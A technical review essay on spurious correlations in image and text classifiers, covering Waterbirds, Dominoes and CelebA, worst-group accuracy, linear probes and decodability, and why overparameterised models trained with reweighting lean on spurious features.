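# Overparameterisation and the decodability of a core feature when a classifier defaults to a spurious one

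## The difference between using a feature and representing it

In machine learning, a classifier is a function, learned from labelled examples, that assigns a label to an input. Some properties of those examples define the label, while others only tend to accompany it. In a collection of bird photographs labelled "waterbird" or "landbird", the bird determines the correct label. Most waterbirds have water behind them, so a rule based on the background is also right most of the time. The bird is the core feature, and the background is a spurious feature, meaning that it agrees with the label in most training examples but does not define it. Neural networks often learn something close to the background rule, including on problems that were not constructed to test for it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022)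 cite networks for recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals.

Suppose a network labels a duck in a forest as a landbird. Its internal activations may not distinguish ducks from woodpeckers, or they may distinguish them perfectly well while the final layer gives that distinction too little weight relative to the trees. Both produce the same wrong label, so we can't tell from the error alone which explanation is right. The difference matters for fixing the error, because retraining the final layer on the same activations can help only if they still encode the type of bird. We therefore have to measure what a classifier uses separately from what can be decoded from its activations.

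### Waterbirds and Dominoes

Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset in which the experimenters chose the backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They started with the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 photographs, which come with species labels and pixel-level outlines, and used the outlines to cut out the birds and paste them onto scenes from the Places collection. Seabirds such as gulls and waterfowl such as mallards count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, because a test set with the training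 proportions would contain too few of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) applies a statistical method for shifting populations to the same dataset.

The 4,795 training images divide into 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. These figures are worth checking in secondary sources, because some match them to the wrong groups. Kirichenko and colleagues give 56 as the number of landbirds on water, and so does *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025). The original paper names waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images. The 95% rule does not expose the mistake, since 56 out of 1,113 and 184 out of 3,682 are both 5%. The mistake probably comes from the order in which the sizes are listed. *ExMap* (2024) gives them as 3,498,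 184, 56 and 1,057, with landbirds and land backgrounds coded 0 and waterbirds and water backgrounds coded 1, so a reader who expects waterbirds to come first will pair every number with the wrong group.

Waterbirds is small, and researchers usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. If bird type can be recovered from such a network, the earlier training may be partly responsible. The Dominoes images are therefore a useful complement. Each one stacks two pictures. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST. The bottom half is harder to classify and comes in three versions: a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress from Fashion-MNIST, or a car or a truck from CIFAR-10. The label follows the bottom half in every image, so the bottom is the core feature and the digit on top is the spurious one.

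Kirichenko and colleagues adapted the Dominoes design from earlier work. They trained networks from random initial weights on images in which the digit agreed with the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. The digit is an easy cue because a weighted sum of pixel values is enough to tell a 0 from a 1. Dominoes lets experimenters vary the difficulty of the core feature and the strength of the spurious correlation separately, which the standard version of Waterbirds does not allow.

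### Groups, training and the parts of a network

The label y and the spurious attribute a each take the value +1 or −1. In Waterbirds, y = +1 means a waterbird and a = +1 a water background. The pair (y, a) defines four groups, two majority groups where a = y and two minority groups where a = −y. The correlation strength ρ is the share of training examples with a = y. In Waterbirds it is 4,555 out of 4,795, or 0.95. At ρ = 1 the minority groups are empty, and nothing in the training set indicates which of the two features defines the label.

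Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The training algorithm adjusts the network to make its average loss over the training examples as small as possible, where the loss is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. With ρ = 0.95, majority examples supply 95% of the terms in that average. A classifier that followed the background alone would be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images and wrong on every duck in a forest. Worst-group accuracy brings this out. One computes the accuracy within each of the four groups and reports the lowest, which for the background rule is zero. The two measures also separate in practice: the ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019 reached 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% on its worst group. (Their average weights the groups by their training proportions, since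 the test set itself has evenly split backgrounds.)

A network of this kind has two parts. All the layers but the last turn an image into a list of numbers, called the representation. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the list has 2,048 entries. The last layer multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results, and with two classes the sign of the total gives the label. A linear probe has the same form as the last layer, but a researcher fits it after training, with the rest of the network frozen, to predict a chosen feature. Decodability is the accuracy of such a probe on data where the spurious correlation no longer holds.

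An overparameterised network has more than enough adjustable weights to fit every training example. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use the word for models well beyond the size at which training error reaches zero. At that size, we can learn almost nothing from training accuracy about which feature the network relies on. The 2019 Waterbirds network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and its weakness appeared only on new images.

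### An example with two coordinates

A two-entry representation shows how a classifier can fail on a feature that it represents perfectly. Suppose the representation is (3a, y), where the first coordinate encodes the background at three times the scale of the second, which encodes the bird. If the last layer has weights (1, 1), the output is 3a + y.

| Group | Training images in Waterbirds | Representation (3a, y) | Output 3a + y | Label from the output | Output of a probe with weights (0, 1) |
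|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | (−3, −1) | −4 | landbird | −1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | (3, 1) | 4 | waterbird | 1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | (3, −1) | 2 | waterbird (wrong) | −1 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | (−3, 1) | −2 | landbird (wrong) | 1 |

The output has the sign of a in every row. The classifier is therefore wrong on every example with a = −y, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Yet a probe with weights (0, 1) returns y for every example.

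Is the core feature in the representation? It is, in the strongest sense one could ask for, because one coordinate equals the label exactly. Had the representation been (3a, 0), the same last layer would have given every image the same label as before, and no probe could have recovered the bird. So a worst-group accuracy of zero is compatible with a perfect record of the core feature and with none. (In a real network a successful probe leaves room for dispute about what the network has learned, but here the coordinate is there by construction.)

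The classifier gets minority examples right only if the last layer gives the core feature enough weight. With general weights (w₁, w₂), the output for a minority example is y(w₂ − 3w₁), which has the correct sign only if w₂ is greater than 3w₁. The weights (1, 1) don't meet this condition, but changing them to (1, 4) makes the classifier correct in all four groups without changing the representation. Last-layer retraining applies this idea by refitting the final weights and keeping everything before them fixed.

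We can test whether the output depends on the core feature by changing that feature while holding the other fixed. With weights (1, 1), changing the bird moves the output by 2 and changing the background moves it by 6. The classifier therefore relies on the bird less than on the background, but still relies on it to some extent, even though the bird never decides the label. The repaired weights (1, 4) leave the reliance on the background at 6 and raise the reliance on the bird to 8, so the bird determines the label whenever the two features conflict, but only by a margin of 1. A classifier can therefore have high worst-group accuracy and still use the spurious feature.

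If an experiment deletes the background by setting the first coordinate to 0, the original classifier outputs just y, so a classifier that was wrong on every minority image is right on every image without a background. Success on such images shows that the core feature reaches the output, but not that it would outweigh a conflicting background. Deletion can also favour one class. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a blacked-out top half in a Dominoes image may still resemble a 1 more than a 0, because a 1 usually has fewer white pixels. In the example, this would correspond to a first coordinate other than 0.

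The additive form of the example has some empirical support. On Waterbirds, the same team found that the sum of a trained network's outputs for the bird alone and the background alone closely approximated its output for the full image. The example does leave out memorisation. Its classifier gets the minority examples wrong even in training, whereas an overparameterised network fits them. To fit them, the example's representation would need more coordinates.

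### Why the probe needs data without the correlation

The earlier representation (3a, 0) contains nothing about the bird, but a probe that reads only its first coordinate will agree with the label on 95% of any data with ρ = 0.95. On its own, that figure would look like good evidence that the network represents birds. On data where half of each class appears on each background, the same probe scores 50%, which is chance. The evaluation data must therefore have no correlation between background and label.

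The data used to fit the probe also matter. Suppose a logistic-regression probe (the standard linear classifier) on the representation (3a, y) starts at zero and takes one step of gradient descent. Its new weights are proportional to the average of y times the representation, which is (3(2ρ − 1), 1). At ρ = 0.95 this is (2.7, 1). Because 3 × 2.7 is far greater than 1, the probe gets every minority example wrong, just as the classifier did, and an experimenter who stopped there would conclude that the bird is missing from a representation that contains it perfectly. At ρ = 0.5 the first entry is zero, so the weights already point along (0, 1) after one step.

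At ρ = 1, longer training does not help, because the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of 1 are (0.3, 0.1), and a probe with these weights still follows the background. (The margin is the output multiplied by the correct label.) At any ρ below 1, the minority examples eventually push the two-coordinate probe towards (0, 1), because no other direction gives every example as large a margin for weights of the same size. But a representation with hundreds of coordinates offers other ways to fit the minority examples.

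Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied almost exactly this case. Each input had 300 coordinates: the spurious attribute multiplied by 10, the label itself, and 298 coordinates of random noise. They trained a linear classifier by ERM on 1,000 examples with ρ = 0.9 and tested it on data with ρ = 0.1. It fitted every training example but scored below 40% on the test, even though the label was one of its inputs.

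The explanation is that when some linear rule fits all the data, gradient descent approaches the smallest set of weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A small weight on the large spurious coordinate is enough to fit the majority examples, and small weights on the noise coordinates can fit the few minority ones. Puli and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions (a small enough minority, a large enough scale for the spurious coordinate and enough noise dimensions) the resulting weights violate the same inequality as in the example above, with their scale factor in place of the 3. Their classifier had fewer weights than training examples, so this can happen even without overparameterisation. They were explaining classifiers rather than probes, but a linear probe is a linear classifier, and one fitted to correlated data can fail in the same way.

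In their Dominoes experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the probe to a held-out set with equal numbers from each group and reported its worst-group accuracy on a test set balanced the same way. When the groups in a dataset's held-out images differ in size, they keep all of the smallest group and randomly subsample the others to match it. If the feature being probed is the label itself, the fitted probe can also replace the original last layer, so a single fit both measures decodability and repairs the classifier.

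## Why larger models were found to rely more on the spurious feature

Larger networks usually make fewer errors on new examples, and the improvement often continues well into the overparameterised range. Before 2020, most evidence for this pattern concerned average error. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues also measured worst-group error (100% minus worst-group accuracy). As their models grew, average error fell but worst-group error rose.

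The rise occurred under reweighting, a form of training that multiplies each example's loss by 1/p, where p is its group's share of the training set, so that all four groups contribute equally to the total. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, and the 5% of images that the background rule misclassifies make up half of the weighted total. Reweighting requires group labels for the training images but not for the test images.

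### Small and large models on two image datasets

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs. The task is to label a person's hair as blond or not blond, and gender is the spurious feature because few of the blond people are men. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet10, a ten-layer network, at widths from 1 to 96, where width sets the number of channels in each layer.

The Waterbirds experiment passed each photograph through a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, without training it further. It then multiplied the network's activations by a random matrix, replaced negative results with zero, and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting numbers, called random features. The size of the model is the number of random features, which ranged from 1 to 10,000.

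| Reweighted model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet10 of width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large widths | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models with zero training error | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The large models had their highest test error on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they classified every training example from those groups correctly. They must have fitted these examples using details that do not carry over to new images, which Sagawa and colleagues call memorising. The small models learned a more general rule. A large model could have used that rule and memorised only the few examples it gets wrong, so the ability to memorise does not by itself explain the failure.

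Under ordinary ERM, without reweighting, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, regardless of model size. Very large models had the lowest average errors, 4.6% and 4.2% respectively. Small models therefore don't generally avoid the spurious feature. Reweighting steered them towards the core feature, and this benefit faded in larger models. On Waterbirds, the best reweighted model with zero training error did barely better than ERM.

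### A simulation that varies the correlation and the noise

Groups in real photographs can differ in many ways besides the label and the spurious attribute, so Sagawa and colleagues built artificial data in which they differ only in these two. Each input has 200 coordinates. The first 100, the core coordinates, each equal the label y plus random noise of variance 100. The other 100, the spurious coordinates, each equal the spurious attribute a plus noise of variance 1. Averaging 100 coordinates divides the noise variance by 100, so the average of the core coordinates has variance 1 and the average of the spurious ones has variance 0.01. As a result, the sign of the core average gives the wrong label about 16% of the time, while the sign of the spurious average almost always matches a.

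They drew 3,000 training points with ρ = 0.9 and fitted reweighted logistic regressions on random features, as they had for Waterbirds. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data. For very large models, the error levelled off at about 55%. They then removed the information in the spurious coordinates by centring them on zero instead of on the spurious attribute *a*. The lowest worst-group error then came from a large model, so the harm from increasing model size depended on the spurious feature being informative.

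Large models did worse than small ones only when both ρ and the spurious-core information ratio were high enough. With equal groups (ρ = 0.5), large models had lower worst-group error than every small model. The spurious-core information ratio is the noise variance of the core coordinates divided by that of the spurious ones, and it is 100 in the standard simulation. Sagawa and colleagues varied it by changing only the spurious noise, so the best possible classifier based on the core feature stayed the same. Small models outperformed large ones only when the ratio was about 1 or more, and the gap widened as the ratio rose. A higher ratio barely affected the small models, whereas a higher ρ hurt both small and large models.

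### Why the smallest weights favour the spurious feature

To explain these results, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a simpler model in which memorisation can be defined exactly. Each input has one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate and N noise coordinates. When N is much larger than the number of training examples n, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. A linear classifier can then add a multiple of one example's noise vector to its weights, which changes its output on that example while barely changing its output on the others. An example counts as memorised if this multiple is large enough. Adding noise coordinates makes the model larger and increases its capacity to memorise.

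With enough noise coordinates, many different sets of weights classify every training example correctly. As in Puli and colleagues' example, gradient descent moves towards the direction of the max-margin solution, the smallest weights w that satisfy y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

The group weights do not appear in that condition, so reweighting does not change the solution. This follows from the shape of the logistic loss, which is approximately e^(−m) for an example with a large margin m. Multiplying the loss by 62 has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 62, or about 4.1. That is a large difference early in training, when margins are small. But once a model classifies every training example correctly, it can always reduce the loss further by scaling up its parameters, so the margins grow without limit and a fixed shift of 4.1 becomes negligible. In a model too small to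 fit every example, this growth never starts, and the group weights continue to affect the solution.

The regularisation experiments fit this account. An L2 penalty adds a cost for large weights, and when Sagawa and colleagues made it strong enough, even their large models no longer reached zero training error. Reweighting then worked much better in large models, although their average error rose. The penalty did not remove the effect of size everywhere. With a penalty of 0.1, the best worst-group error on CelebA still came from a small model, while on Waterbirds larger models seemed to do better. (*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) later examined the roles of regularisation and overparameterisation together.)

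The remaining question is why the smallest weight vector w uses the spurious feature. The noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each memorised example adds separately to the squared length of w. Two kinds of classifier are the extreme cases.

A classifier that uses only the spurious coordinate can give every majority example a sufficient margin with one moderate weight. (The proof uses 1.3125.) That weight pushes every minority example to the wrong side, so the classifier must memorise all n_min of them. Proposition 1 states that there is a classifier of this kind with

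‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ n_min / σ²,

where σ² is the typical squared length of a noise vector and the γs are constants.

A classifier that uses only the core coordinate has no special difficulty with minority examples. But the core coordinate is noisy, so in every group a fixed fraction of examples falls short of the required margin, and the classifier must memorise those. Proposition 2 states that every classifier of this kind has

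‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ n / σ².

The amount of memorisation needed to use the spurious feature therefore grows with the number of minority examples, while the amount needed to use the core feature grows with the size of the whole training set. If the minority is a small enough fraction of the data, using the spurious feature requires less memorisation.

A simple count illustrates this, though it is not the theorem itself. In a training set of 3,000 points where the core coordinate has noise variance 1 and the spurious coordinate has no noise, the core coordinate has the wrong sign for about 15.9% of the points. A classifier based on the core coordinate must therefore memorise about 476 points, while one based on the spurious coordinate must memorise only the minority points. At ρ = 0.9 there are 300 minority points, so using the spurious feature requires less memorisation. At ρ = 0.8 there are 600, so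 using the core feature requires less. The two counts are equal at ρ ≈ 0.84.

Counting memorised points treats them all alike, but a point that barely misses its margin needs a smaller correction than one far on the wrong side. If the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular and we neglect the feature's own weight, each point adds the square of its shortfall to the squared norm of the weights, in units of 1/σ². The smallest squared norm per point is then 4ρ(1 − ρ) for a classifier that uses only the spurious feature and about 0.46 for one that uses only the core feature. The spurious value is 0.36 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.64 at ρ = 0.8, so the preference still flips between the two features, now at ρ ≈ 0.87.

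Both calculations compare pure strategies, whereas an actual classifier can use some of each feature. Theorem 1 covers every classifier that fits the data, including the mixed ones, and its conditions are much stricter:

- ρ is at least 1 − 1/2001, or about 0.9995.
- The core noise has variance 1 or more, and the spurious noise has a variance of at most 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples.
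- The training set contains at least 100 minority examples.
- The noise vectors are not too long (σ² is at most n_maj/600²), and N is sufficiently large.

Under these conditions, the max-margin classifier has, with high probability, a worst-group error of at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. The theorem compares this with a model that has no noise coordinates and is trained with reweighting at the same ρ, with core variance 1 and no spurious noise. That model's worst-group error is below 1/4 as the numbers of majority and minority examples both go to infinity.

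The first and third conditions together require more than 200,000 training examples. At ρ = 0.9995, Waterbirds would contain about two minority images instead of 240. The theorem therefore proves that the mechanism can make a large model fail badly, but not that it explains the Waterbirds result. The evidence for the mechanism at ordinary correlation strengths comes from the simulation, where increasing model size was harmful at ρ = 0.9.

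### Subsampling and what it reveals about the frozen features

If a model's relative reliance on the two features depends on how many majority examples the core feature fails to fit, removing majority examples should make the model rely more on the core feature. In the counting example at ρ = 0.9, we could keep the 300 minority points and a random 300 of the 2,700 majority points. The model would still have to memorise 300 points if it used the spurious feature, but now only about 95 if it used the core feature.

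Sagawa and colleagues tested this by reducing every group to the size of the smallest one and training on what remained, which on CelebA was 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model trained on all the images. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. With subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group error as well as lower average error on CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data. Reweighting and subsampling both give the groups equal total weight, but only subsampling removes some of the conditions y(w·x) ≥ 1 that the final weights must satisfy. The subsampled network's average error was still higher than the 4.6% of the large ERM network trained on every CelebA image.

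The Waterbirds experiment also shows that the core feature was decodable at model sizes where the reweighted classifier failed to use it properly, although Sagawa and colleagues did not present this as a result about decodability. The ResNet-18 was frozen and the random matrix was never trained, so a model of a given size passed the same kind of representation to its last layer under either method. Only the data and the weighting used to fit that layer differed. A logistic regression fitted to 224 group-balanced images is a linear probe for bird type, and the large ones had worst-group error comparable to or lower than that of the best reweighted model, which was 26.6%. Large reweighted models had worst-group errors of 42.4% or more.

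This result applies only to features learned from ImageNet, which the Waterbirds labels never influenced. It does not show whether training a whole network on correlated data would have preserved or erased information about the bird. The CelebA experiment does not settle that either, because subsampling retrained all the layers, and the successful network may have had a different representation from the one that failed.

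Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, came closer to testing a trained representation. They corrected overparameterised networks after training, either by retraining the last layer or by changing the threshold at which the network assigns a class. With these corrections, overparameterisation could improve both average and worst-case performance. At least in the settings they studied, improving performance on rare groups did not require training the rest of the network differently.

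### Why a study of ordinary training found no harm

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached a conclusion that looks like the opposite of the 2020 one. They studied cases where the groups are unlabelled, so they trained with ordinary ERM. They varied the depth or width of several families of image network, and of the language model BERT. The tasks were Waterbirds, blond hair and lipstick in CelebA (with earrings as the spurious feature for lipstick), and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a classifier decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are the spurious feature. Some networks started from pretrained weights and others from random ones.

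Worst-group error did not increase with size in any of these comparisons. For networks trained from random weights it stayed about the same. For pretrained networks it fell steadily on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and stayed level on the two CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet18. (The paper does not specify whether this is a relative change or a difference in percentage points.)

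Much of the apparent conflict comes from the training objective. Sagawa and colleagues also found no deterioration with size under ERM. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-features experiment on Waterbirds with ERM, the worst-group error stayed around 50% beyond 1,000 features. The 2020 deterioration occurred because reweighting gave small models an advantage that they lacked under ERM and that large models lost.

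The level of error also matters when we interpret a flat trend. Pham and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy for ERM of 39.47% on Waterbirds and 58.41% on the CelebA hair task. They compare these with the 84.6% and 88.3% that the creators of Waterbirds obtained using group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the loss of the worst-performing group. So the finding that size does not hurt applies to models that were already performing badly on the rare groups, and Pham and colleagues recommend group DRO where group labels exist.

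The two Waterbirds experiments also differ in what a larger model gains from pretraining. In the 2020 experiment, every model received the same ResNet-18 activations, and a larger model only used a larger number of random combinations of them. A pretrained ResNet-152 has learned its own features from ImageNet, and these may separate bird types better than those of a ResNet-18. The improvement that Pham and colleagues found may come from these better features rather than from spare capacity. Their networks trained from random weights did not improve with size, which supports this reading.

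Class balance also affected the trend. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained image and language models with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters. They balanced the classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds, instead of all four groups, so they did not need labels for the backgrounds. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12% among models that fitted all their training data. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, accuracy stayed level or fell as size increased. When they repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with balanced classes, the benefit of size on Waterbirds became much stronger. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy without changing the trend.

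| Experiment | Training | Starting point | Worst-group performance as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Group reweighting | CelebA from scratch, Waterbirds on frozen features | Worse |
| Sagawa and colleagues | ERM | The same | Poor at every size |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Group subsampling | The same | Better |
| Pham and colleagues | ERM | Random weights | About the same |
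| Pham and colleagues | ERM | Pretrained weights | Better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, level on CelebA |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Suitable class balancing | Pretrained weights | Generally better |

Which balancing method is suitable depends on whether the rare examples are in the larger or the smaller class. Waterbirds has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird. Discarding landbirds until the classes match reduces the 184 landbirds on water to about 56, and LaBonte and colleagues found that this lowered worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, the rare group, blond men, is in the smaller class, so discarding people who are not blond removes no blond men, and worst-group accuracy rose.

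Instead of discarding data, one can show the smaller class more often or give it more weight in the loss. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, worst-group accuracy under both methods fell over long training until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the rare group within the smaller class. Based on the max-margin argument, we would also expect the benefit of extra weight to fade in a model that can fit all its training data.

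Their summary of the 2020 experiments contains an error that obscures this agreement. Sagawa and colleagues observed the deterioration with group reweighting, in ResNet10 networks and in random-features models. The summary instead describes them as varying the width of ResNet-18 networks trained by ERM on imbalanced classes, which would make the 2020 results contradict those of Pham and colleagues.

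### Tests from 2025 and 2026

According to the memorisation argument, a network may fit minority examples separately from the rule it applies to the majority. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) offers evidence of this in networks trained by ERM. In its experiments, training accuracy for the minority groups depended heavily on a small set of neurons. Interfering with those neurons lowered minority accuracy substantially but had little effect on majority accuracy. This supports the idea that networks fit minority and majority examples by partly separate means, but does not establish whether a larger network memorises more.

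*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) analyses last-layer retraining with fewer parameters than examples, where often no linear classifier fits all the data. It considers unequal classes rather than spurious groups. Reweighting works in this setting, but the best weight is larger than the usual one, which is the ratio of the class sizes. For example, if the smaller class makes up 20% of the data and there is one parameter for every five examples, the usual weight is 4, but the paper's formula for the squared loss gives 7. If the two classes are Gaussian clouds, each centred two standard deviations from their midpoint, the formulas give an error of about 5.5% on the worse class with a weight of 7, and 9.1% after discarding data to equalise the classes. The advantage of subsampling that Sagawa and colleagues found is therefore specific to models that can fit all their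 training data. For models that cannot, subsampling can give a higher error than reweighting.

Among much larger models, the relationship between size and worst-group accuracy differed across two datasets. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images with text descriptions, without further training on either test task. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. The rank correlation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA, but only 0.05 and not statistically significant on UrbanCars, where both the background and an added object are spurious cues to the type of car.

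The larger models in this collection often differ from the smaller ones in other ways. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in the size of the image network, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was on average 0.56% lower on CelebA and 4.22% lower on UrbanCars. Individual results on UrbanCars varied widely, with 12 comparisons favouring the larger model and 13 the smaller. The amount of training data was a steadier predictor, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.41. These figures count against any general rule that larger models are either more robust or less robust. They do not test the memorisation argument, because nobody set ρ in the training data or checked whether the models had fitted all of it.

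The most direct challenge to balancing the data is Chou and Hoang's *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026). They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on sequences of five integers from 0 to 19. The label is whether the sum is odd or even, and the spurious feature is whether the largest integer is odd or even. Every training set had 16,384 sequences, whatever the value of ρ. A run counted as a success if, at any regular check, the network correctly labelled all 2,048 test sequences in which the spurious feature gives the wrong answer.

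Networks with two layers and two attention heads never succeeded at ρ = 0.5, but they succeeded in 43% of runs at ρ = 0.7 and 77% at ρ = 0.9. For networks with one layer and one head, the success rate fell from 33% to 7% to 0%, apparently because the spurious feature crowded out the true rule. Chou and Hoang suggest that, at high ρ, a network soon fits the majority examples so well that they almost stop contributing to the gradient. In the networks they examined at ρ = 0.9, the gradient from the minority examples ended up about 9 to 17 times as large as the gradient from the majority. They suggest that a network with enough capacity can then reorganise around the true rule, though their evidence for this is correlational. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 larger networks succeeded at ρ = 0.9, but 15 of those later lost the solution.

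The number of memorised examples does not predict this pattern. The sum has no noise, so a network that computes it correctly has nothing to memorise. A network that relies on the largest integer has to memorise every minority example, which at ρ = 0.5 means half the training set. By this count, the true rule should have its greatest advantage at ρ = 0.5, yet the two-layer, two-head networks never found it there. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2020. In their simulations, the spurious feature had an advantage because it was less noisy, but they noted that a model could also favour a spurious feature because the rule based on the core feature, though accurate, was more complex.

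## Early evidence that unused features are suppressed

Two papers used artificial data to study what happens when one predictive feature is simpler than another. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested which features a network's output depends on. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested which features a probe can recover from the network's activations.

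At the time, researchers disagreed about what happens inside a network to information that it doesn't need. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed in 2017 that deep networks compress away whatever is irrelevant to the task, but others disputed how general this is. Several teams had decoded properties unrelated to the label, such as position in the image, from trained image networks. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, yet Hermann and Kornblith found in 2019 that shape was easier than texture to decode from the convolutional layers of one such network. Nobody knows exactly how shape and texture relate to the labels in ImageNet, so both 2020 papers used datasets built to let the experimenter set that relationship.

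### Testing reliance by randomising features

Shah and colleagues define a feature's complexity as the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. Their simplest feature is a single coordinate that lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one cut separates the classes. In a "5-slab" coordinate, the two classes alternate over five separate intervals, so a classifier needs four cuts. A 7-slab coordinate needs six. Any one of these coordinates is enough to predict the label perfectly.

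Shah and colleagues also built an image dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, which stacks a handwritten 0 on a car for one class and a handwritten 1 on a truck for the other. It uses the same digits and vehicles as the car-and-truck version of Dominoes, with ρ fixed at 1. The definition of complexity does not give a number for photographs, so they treat the digit as the counterpart of the linear coordinate and the vehicle as the counterpart of the slabs.

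The experiment measured a trained network's reliance on a set of features by replacing those features in each test input with values drawn at random from the whole dataset, leaving the label and all other features unchanged. If accuracy falls to chance, the network depends on the randomised features; if accuracy does not change, the network does not use them. The results are reported as AUC, which measures how well the network's output ranks positive examples above negative ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5 when the classes are balanced.

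| Dataset | Simple feature | Complex features | AUC, simple feature randomised | AUC, complex features randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | One linear coordinate | 49 5-slab coordinates | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | One 5-slab coordinate | 49 7-slab coordinates | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Digit | Car or truck | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The ranges cover several kinds of network, including four standard image networks on MNIST-CIFAR. Randomising the complex features did not shift the distribution of the networks' numerical outputs, and the networks did not become less confident when the vehicle contradicted the digit.

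These networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate from the synthetic data, the same networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, and GoogLeNet distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it was given only the vehicles. Even a larger network, with 2,000 hidden units, relied only on the linear coordinate when the data also contained 249 complex ones.

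In another experiment, they started from a network that already classified by 7-slab coordinates, mixed its weights with random ones, and trained the result on data that included a linear coordinate. If the random weights made up at least half of the mixture, the network ended up relying only on the linear coordinate. If they made up less, it still relied on the slabs, but considerably less than before. So training can reduce a network's reliance on a feature it already uses.

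In all these experiments ρ was 1, so the simple feature correctly predicted the label of every training example. Shah and colleagues relaxed this condition in one experiment by making the linear coordinate uninformative for 10% of the inputs, so the best linear rule was right 95% of the time. The other 49 coordinates were 7-slabs that predicted the label perfectly.

The networks fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples but scored only about 94% to 95% on the test set, and randomising the linear coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance. They had evidently memorised many of the training examples that could not be classified from the linear coordinate, even though any of the slabs would have been enough to classify them correctly. Sagawa and colleagues' large models similarly memorised minority examples. In Waterbirds, however, a forest behind a duck clearly indicates the wrong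 class, whereas the linear coordinate here was close to zero on the ambiguous examples.

### What the hidden layer could still contain

The randomisation test measures how much a network relies on a feature, and Shah and colleagues did not fit any probes. Their results would be the same for a network that represents the complex feature perfectly but gives it no weight in the last layer.

Their mathematical result is more informative about the representation. It concerns a network with one hidden layer of k units, trained on inputs with d coordinates. The first coordinate, x₁, equals the label. The second, x₂, is 0 for the negative class and randomly +1 or −1 for the positive class, so a classifier needs two thresholds to use it. The rest are noise. Shah and colleagues prove that, after a fixed number of training steps, the weights on x₁ have very probably reached a size of about 2/√k. The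 weights on x₂ are smaller by a factor of roughly √d and have barely moved from their random starting values.

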